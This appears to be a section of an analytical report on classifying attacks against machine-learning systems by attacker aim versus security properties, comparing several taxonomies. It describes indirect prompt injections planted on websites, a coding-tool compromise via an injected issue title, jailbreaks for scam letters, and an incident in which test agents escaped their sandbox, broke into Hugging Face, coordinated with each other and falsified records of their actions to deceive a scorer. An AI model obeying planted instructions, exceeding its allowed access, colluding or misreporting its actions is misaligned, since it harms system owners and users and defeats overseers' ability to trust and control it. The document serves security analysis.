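One of Vassilev and colleagues' examples fits their definitions badly. Some factories and power plants use a learning system to detect attacks on their control equipment, and retrain it on data from daily operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector accepts such signals as normal and later misses the real attack. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this under availability, but the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, which matches their definition of an integrity violation. The attack on the detector is fraud by aim, since the attacker gains when the detector raises no alarm, even if the later attack on the plant is ordinary sabotage.

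### Attacks that violate several properties

Each of these taxonomies has to handle attacks that violate more than one property. Siva Kumar and colleagues name all the properties that apply. They assign integrity and availability to adversarial reprogramming, confidentiality and integrity to backdoors, and all three to attacks that exploit bugs in the software a learning system depends on.

Their definitions are a bigger problem than their labels. They define confidentiality as only authorised people being able to access the system's components, and integrity as only authorised people being able to modify the system. Yet they judge that seven of their eleven attacks, including evasion and model extraction, break no traditional rule about access. Someone who submits a disguised payment has modified the payment, not the system, so read literally, the definition of integrity doesn't cover the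 attack. Calling it an integrity attack makes sense only if integrity covers the system's behaviour as well as its parts. Similarly, a customer who extracts a model was authorised to ask each question but not to have the model.

Vassilev and colleagues draw the attacker's objectives for predictive systems, such as classifiers, as three separate circles, but the same attack can appear in more than one circle. Model poisoning appears under both availability and integrity, as does clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls training records but not their labels. The overlap is larger for generative systems, which produce text or images. For these systems, the index lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and a further objective, misuse.

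The index also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, which describes the attacker's route into the system rather than a property the owner loses. Since June 2025, the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so individual entries may change.

"Privacy" in this taxonomy covers what others call confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues chose the word because the field uses it for secrets about both the model and the training data. They also distinguish it from keeping data confidential during training. Even if a developer uses cryptography to hide every record while the model is learning, the finished model may still reveal some of them in its answers. Papernot and colleagues treat privacy as a fourth property alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability.

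An earlier edition mixed different kinds of category. In January 2024, NIST said it covered four major types of attack: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Evasion and poisoning are techniques, while privacy is something the owner or a customer loses. Abuse meant planting false information in a source, such as a web page, that an AI system later reads.

Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise the current edition for repetition. For example, it gives model poisoning three identifiers, and it describes the same prompt-injection attack in two entries with different names, each written in terms of a different objective. Their own guide sorts attacks into eleven types by technique and lists eleven impacts separately, grouping only the impacts by property. Each attack then needs only one description, but it can still be linked to more than one impact. Data poisoning, for example, leads both to a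 malfunctioning model and to leaked training data.

Kiribuchi and colleagues provide a table for looking up attacks by their impact. Under leaked training data, it lists only the attacks that gather information about that data. It omits data poisoning, although their main table links poisoning to such leaks. An investigator who started from a leak and used the lookup table might never check whether someone had added records to the training set.

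Wang and Luan classify attacks by whether influence runs from data to model, as in poisoning, or from model to data, as in membership inference. They treat security objectives as a separate axis, which sensibly avoids forcing the two schemes together. But in their table of ten attacks, they give each attack exactly one objective, with five under privacy, five under integrity and none under availability.

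The column is probably empty because Wang and Luan's four directions focus on attacks that extract or change something, whereas a sponge input mainly uses up computing time. The gap doesn't mean that such attacks are rare, since they mention inputs that exhaust a system's resources. The single tick for poisoning also omits the increased leakage they describe elsewhere in the survey. Their table records what each attack commonly targets and leaves out the exceptions.

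### Cylance and Tesla

Neelou and Polyakov's 2021 slides, *The History of Adversarial AI*, classify the evasion of Cylance's malware detector under integrity and the fooling of Tesla's autopilot under availability. This looks inconsistent, because in both cases someone altered a model's input and the model made a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into the oncoming lane, and they list evasion only under integrity.

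The effect on the service might justify the split. The Cylance detector kept running and checking other files, while a driver can no longer safely use an autopilot that misreads the road. Papernot and colleagues reason similarly about cars. They treat a misread traffic sign that makes a car accelerate as an attack on integrity, but say that an image that forces a car to stop may cause a denial of service by blocking the highway.

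This principle is hard to apply to the slides. A car that swerves is still driving, so availability fits only if the driver has to stop using the autopilot. Cylance's customers also lost the protection they were paying for against any file that carried the added text. Both incidents could go under availability if judged by the service, and both belong under integrity if judged by the model's answers, so the slides' labels require a different standard for each.

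A better principle is whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Someone spreading malware needs the detector to classify a specific file as harmless, whereas someone who wants to cause an accident or discredit the manufacturer may be satisfied with any serious error by the car. Vassilev and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for poisoning, treating errors on a few chosen inputs as integrity violations and general degradation as an availability violation.

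This principle produces both labels from the attacker's aim. The malware case is fraud, which the simple mapping turns into integrity, and the car case is sabotage, which it turns into availability. Polyakov had used the three aims in earlier work, so he may have translated them into properties this way, but that is a guess. For Cylance at least, the aim would be that of an imagined attacker, because security researchers carried out the attack to demonstrate the weakness.

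If the labels do come from the attacker's aims, we can learn little from them about what the owner lost. The label "availability" might lead a Tesla engineer to think of backup computers and spare capacity, which wouldn't help a car that misreads a road marking because the backup would probably make the same mistake.

### Who might attack, and what to protect

An owner can use these aims to estimate who will attack and why. The bank can expect fraud from thieves, who need an account and a way to collect the money. Espionage is more likely to come from rivals who want the model or from criminals preparing a later fraud. Sabotage appeals to extortionists, competitors and people with a grudge. These groups differ in budget, patience and how much they fear being noticed. A thief will stop when an attack costs more than it earns, but someone with a grudge may continue.

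The three properties help an owner choose controls, often before anyone knows who the attacker is. The bank can protect confidentiality by revealing less in each answer, integrity by checking its training data and inputs, and availability by adding capacity and limiting the time spent on each payment. Siva Kumar and colleagues intended their list for this kind of work. Microsoft's engineers use it to identify threats to a machine-learning system before deploying the system, and the company's security teams use it to classify the weaknesses they find.

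This purpose makes Vassilev and colleagues' treatment of poisoning easier to justify. Poisoning that ruins accuracy usually shows up in the performance figures that owners already monitor, much as an outage does, so an engineer may reasonably group it with other visible failures. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning aimed at a few inputs notoriously hard to defend against. The poisoned plant detector doesn't belong with those visible failures, because it could perform normally in every routine test and still miss the one signal that matters.

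Knowing which property an attack threatens only narrows the choice of controls. Wang and Luan list altering a model's outputs as a defence against two attacks on confidentiality, model extraction and membership inference, but they list changing the training method as a defence against attacks on both confidentiality and integrity. Some controls strengthen one property but weaken another. Wang and Luan cite research suggesting that adversarial training, which protects a model against evasion, can make the model easier to extract. They also describe a defence that protects confidentiality by compromising the integrity of the thief's model. The owner hides a signal in the model's answers, which plants a backdoor in any copy trained on them.

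The bank faces a trade-off of this kind when it decides what to do with payments the model can't score. At 6 payments per second, a ten-minute failure affects 3,600 payments. If one in 1,000 is normally criminal, letting them all through admits about four criminal payments, while blocking them all stops nearly 3,600 honest ones. That favours letting them through if the failure is an accident. But a thief who caused the failure could send 200 criminal payments during those ten minutes.

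If the bank blocks all payments while the model is down, thieves can't exploit the outage, but a saboteur can stop the bank's business by overloading that one model. The bank could balance these risks by letting small payments through and holding large ones until the model recovers. The limit should depend on whether the bank expects more trouble from thieves or extortionists, which it can't determine from the name of the property it is protecting.

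## Attacks that fit no category, and what recorded incidents show

Polyakov's article dates from 2018, when no widely used language model could browse the web, run commands or make purchases. Models that can do these things have made new kinds of attack possible, some of which are hard to classify as espionage, sabotage or fraud.

### One technique for every aim

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from other text, so the model may follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a document. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it in a web page, email or file for a model to read.

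*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes indirect injections found on live websites and sorts them by the attacker's intent. The last column of the table classifies some of these injections by the three aims.

| Planted instruction | Intent, according to Unit 42 | Category by aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a company's contact data | Leakage of sensitive information | Espionage |
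| Delete your database | Data destruction | Sabotage |
| Send $5,000 to the attacker's account | Unauthorised transaction | Fraud |
| Approve an advertisement for a scam | Getting past content moderation | Fraud |
| Print "cabbage" five million times | Minor resource exhaustion | Sabotage or none |
| Include a recipe for flan | Irrelevant output | Sabotage or none |

Most of these attempts may have achieved nothing. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an advertisement checker in actual use. The effect also depends on the model's permissions. An order to delete a database does nothing if the model can only write summaries, but an agent with access to the database might carry it out. The attacker often can't know which model will read the page, so the same aim can lead to very different amounts of damage.

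The classification of two rows depends on how terms are defined. The contact data probably never appeared in the model's training set, so the first row is espionage only if a model's "data" include the files it can open while it works. That reading is sensible, because otherwise every theft through an AI assistant would fall outside the scheme. Whether the cabbage instruction is sabotage depends on whether its author would be satisfied if the model's owner lost nothing. An author who only wants AI crawlers to leave the page alone would be satisfied, so in that case the instruction is not sabotage.

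Telling fraud from espionage is a harder problem, because every successful injection makes the model do something its owner would not have authorised. It is better to classify these attacks by what the model's wrong decision gives the attacker. The attack is espionage if they gain only information, and fraud if they gain from a payment, an approval or some other action. If any gain counted as fraud, stealing files through an assistant would be fraud too.

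### From an issue title to 4,000 downloads

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. In December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) showed that an attacker could compromise Cline's official releases by using prompt injection against this agent, which ran with broad privileges. He published his findings on 9 February 2026 after getting no response to his earlier warnings, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). In an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project.

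On 17 February, an unauthorised party used a compromised publishing token, a credential for releasing new versions, to publish an altered version of Cline, according to the software vulnerability database OSV (2026). The altered version also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent that is not itself malicious. The maintainers withdrew the release about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, although some machines may have downloaded the release more than once.

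*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the break-in to an issue whose title contained a prompt injection, and LWN relays the same explanation. If that explanation is right, the attack had at least three steps, each of which needs its own classification.

The attacker first got the sorting agent to follow a stranger's instructions, and obtained the publishing token as a result. Because the attacker gained a secret, this step is espionage if credentials the agent can reach count as its data. Under a narrower definition of data, it would be fraud.

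Publishing the altered version of Cline was an ordinary attack on software. It did not depend on a model error, and the main program was identical to the one in the previous legitimate release. Although Cline is an AI product, this step would have worked equally well against software that does not use AI.

The purpose of the last step, installing OpenClaw, is unknown. OpenClaw has full access to the machine it runs on, so the attacker may have planned to steal files with it later. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline observed no malicious behaviour. Installing a well-known, harmless program could also have been a prank or a demonstration. The accounts explain fairly well how the attacker got in, but nobody can assign an aim to the whole incident without evidence of what OpenClaw was for.

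### Misuse

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write letters that trick pensioners into sending him money. He learns nothing secret about the model, the service keeps running for other users, and the provider collects its usual fee. His victims may never have used the chatbot.

NIST's taxonomy treats misuse as a separate objective for attacks on generative systems, alongside availability, integrity and privacy. The separate heading is useful because the other three describe losses to the system, its owner or the people whose data it holds, so none of them covers the pensioners' loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives malicious use its own class, alongside malfunctions and systemic risks. It finds that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and similar crimes is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe these crimes are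 remain limited.

Fraud comes closer to covering misuse than the example suggests. Many providers train their models to refuse such requests, so the man may have to disguise his purpose or use a jailbreak, which is wording that bypasses a model's safeguards. The model then gives an answer that the provider would have refused if it had known all the facts, and the man profits from the result. This meets both conditions for fraud in the technical sense, even though the provider hasn't been cheated out of any money.

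But this classification covers only how he got the answer. If he downloads an open model without safeguards and runs it at home, he can write the same letters without deceiving any owner, and the pensioners lose just as much. The harm to them doesn't depend on whether anyone attacked a learning system. It belongs with attacks that use AI, such as using a cloned voice to persuade a bank clerk to release money. Filing a jailbreak under fraud also puts a request for help with a weapon in the same category as a CV with hidden keywords, although the weapon request could do far more harm to other people.

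### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off, and gave them tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. Some of the agents escaped this environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that serve the site's datasets, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

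Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They soon worked out the answer that the benchmark would accept, but believed that the scorer, the program that marks each attempt, would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues therefore judge that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers.

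Other accounts put more weight on the agents' search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that looking up solutions online was a primary driver, but adds that many agents continued the attack when they already had the right answer. Continuing didn't raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer.

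Classifying an attack by its aim seems to require someone who has an aim. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure what the models could do, and the company calls the agents' behaviour "dangerous actions that no human directed". If only people can have aims, the intrusion falls outside all three categories, as distribution shift does.

That comparison is unconvincing, because the mistakes a model makes when its data change don't serve any goal. The agents, by contrast, divided up work, shared what they found and changed their approach when something failed. A system's aim can be understood as the result that best explains its choices, without assuming that it has feelings or wishes. One way to identify the aim is to ask what would make the system stop. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of useful information about the scorer.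 However, many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, which could also explain some of the drop.

On this reading, the agents' direct aim was to learn a secret about the evaluation, either its answers or its scoring method. The attack is therefore closest to espionage, whichever account of their motive is correct. The motive matters more for prevention, because hiding the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

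The agents also wanted the scorer to accept answers it should have rejected, which resembles fraud. They expected a language model to check their work, but there was none. Similarly, a thief who disguises a payment to get past a screening model has still attempted fraud, even if the bank has switched the model off without the thief knowing.

The target makes this incident harder to classify than the absence of a human attacker does. Hugging Face's servers were ordinary computers, and the agents didn't need to fool a model to get into them. If attacks are classified by their target, the intrusion itself was an attack by AI on conventional software. Only the agents' attempts to learn about and deceive the scorer come close to the three categories, and they fit only if the evaluation counts as part of a learning system.

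The aim also belongs more to the joint project than to each participant. Of 533 agents active on the message board before and during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined because they expected the shared research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers, although they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. Some took risks that made them likely to fail their own tasks. An investigator looking at only one such agent might reasonably conclude that its aim was to help the others.

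An earlier event shows why the effect is a poor guide to the aim. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought down an internal OpenAI service that supplied them with software. The effect was a loss of availability, but by aim the outage was an accident rather than sabotage, because there is no sign that the agents wanted it and it deprived them of a service they were using.

The agents left far more evidence of their aims than human attackers usually do, because they wrote out their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts containing this reasoning, but only six days on OpenAI's premises. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and they couldn't run experiments on the main model involved. Their judgement about the motive is well supported but not certain.

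More cases of this kind will probably need classifying. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. For the most serious incidents, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them.

### What the collections record

Single incidents can't show how common each aim is. That would require a large collection of attacks in which investigators had recorded the attacker's aim, and the best-known collections were not built this way.

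Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, studied 89 attack scenarios. They list 15 from MITRE's ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from research papers, which add up to only 88. They coded each scenario by the attacker's techniques, the stage of machine learning and the type of model, and found that convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition, were among the most frequent targets. They describe attackers' goals only in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A reader could therefore classify most cases of model extraction as espionage, but would need the original reports to tell sabotage from fraud in cases of poisoning and evasion.

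MITRE breaks each ATLAS case study down into the steps the attacker took. Analysts can search and compare these steps but not the attacker's aim, even though the aim is often clear from the story. The 2022 sample has only 15 case studies, so moving one or two to a different category would noticeably change the percentages.

The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports as of March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The database's standard fields include the date, the system, the organisation that used it and the people harmed. Editors can add the attacker's intent through optional classification schemes, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that they do so inconsistently and that most reports contain only the standard fields.

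The database covers every kind of harm involving AI, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a face-recognition error that contributed to a wrongful arrest. The figure of 1,366 is therefore not a count of attacks, and anyone applying the three aims would first have to remove the incidents without an attacker. The AI Vulnerability Database has a similar problem on a smaller scale. When Krawczyk and colleagues examined it, it listed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports, one of which concerns a language model whose assessment of the same neutral sentence changed depending on which country the sentence mentioned.

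Krawczyk and colleagues also cite an analysis of 500 attacks, in a dataset named after ATLAS, of which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployed system. The 2022 study had only 15 ATLAS scenarios, so this analysis needs independent checking before anyone relies on it. It also sorts attacks by target rather than by the attacker's aim, and someone who attacks the data could be trying to spy, sabotage or steal.

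Recent collections of prompt injections do record intent. Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". They had the Gemini model classify the intent of each match, then checked the results by hand. They report six main classes. The last column, added here, gives the closest aim for each.

| Google's class | Example | Closest aim |
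|---|---|---|
| Harmless prank | Change the assistant's tone | None |
| Helpful guidance | Add context to a summary | None |
| Search-engine optimisation | Recommend this business over others | Fraud |
| Deterring AI agents | Open a page of endless text | None or sabotage |
| Exfiltration | Send private data to the attacker | Espionage |
| Destruction | Delete the user's files | Sabotage |

The three aims cover half of these classes well. Most of the rest comes from website owners who are joking, giving helpful instructions or trying to keep AI agents away. Because these owners use the same technique as attackers, a count of injections includes some that aren't attacks.

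Google found that the malicious class grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few cases or hundreds. The researchers found few sophisticated attacks, and many of the pages seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also classifies attacks by intent, including financial fraud, data destruction, theft of access keys and denial of service. Its ten examples show that attackers try all of these, but not how often.

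### How reporting distorts the counts

Even a collection of incidents that recorded the aim of every attack in it would not show how common each aim is, because some kinds of attack are easier to notice than others. An owner usually notices when a service stops, but may not notice a spy copying a model through ordinary queries. Fraud often falls in between, because a bank sees that it has lost money but may not discover that somebody fooled its model.

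Suppose attackers commit 100 acts each of sabotage, fraud and espionage, and a database records 60 of the sabotage cases, 20 of the fraud cases and 5 of the espionage cases (these numbers are invented). Sabotage would then make up 71% of the 85 recorded cases, although it accounts for only a third of the attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues warn that many attacks on AI systems go unreported or come to light only after deployment, but nobody knows what share of attacks with each aim gets recorded, so the figures can't be corrected.

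The AI Incident Database contains 5,499 reports, an average of about four per incident, but a dramatic case can attract far more. Counting reports instead of incidents would also overstate the frequency of attacks that journalists like to write about.

Collections of prompt injections have the opposite bias, because they over-represent attacks that researchers can find without a victim's help. Google's archive excludes most social media and pages that require a login, and researchers can't search private emails and documents. Google and Forcepoint also searched for some of the same phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", so they would have missed attackers who used less familiar wording and may well be more skilful. Unit 42 and Forcepoint belong to companies that sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to publish alarming examples. This doesn't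 make the examples false, but it is another reason not to treat them as a random sample.

### Sorting by steps or by type of threat

ATLAS can classify attacks whose aim is unknown because it records what the attacker did at each stage, such as gathering information, gaining access or running commands. Microsoft engineers developed STRIDE for ordinary software. It sorts threats into six types: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have).

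The Cline incident shows the difference. The table gives one reasonable way to classify it under each scheme.

| Step | By aim | ATLAS stage | STRIDE type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting instructions in an issue title | Espionage | Initial access | Elevation of privilege |
| Obtaining the publishing token | Espionage | Credential access | Information disclosure |
| Releasing an altered version | Outside the categories | Initial access to users' machines | Spoofing, tampering |
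| Installing OpenClaw | Unknown | Execution | Tampering |

Every step has an entry in the ATLAS column, although nobody has established what the attacker wanted. The column also lists the steps in order, so a defender can see that stopping the first would have prevented the rest. Classifying the steps by the three aims puts the first two in one category and leaves the third without one.

STRIDE includes threats that attackers seldom pursue for their own sake, such as gaining extra privileges. A classification by aim therefore leaves out the most important weakness in Cline's setup, which was an agent with broad privileges that took instructions from strangers.

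Repudiation is an even clearer case. At least 20% of the agents in the Hugging Face transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% succeeded in falsifying parts of it, though Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale tests. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, so a classification by aim treats this as one more step towards fraud. For investigators it is a separate and more serious problem, because they have to infer the aim from the altered record.

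Both schemes leave out information that classifying by aim keeps. STRIDE classes any poisoning of the bank's training data as tampering, whether a thief or a saboteur did it. It also has no obvious category for the man with the scam letters if he has a valid account and the chatbot does what he asks.
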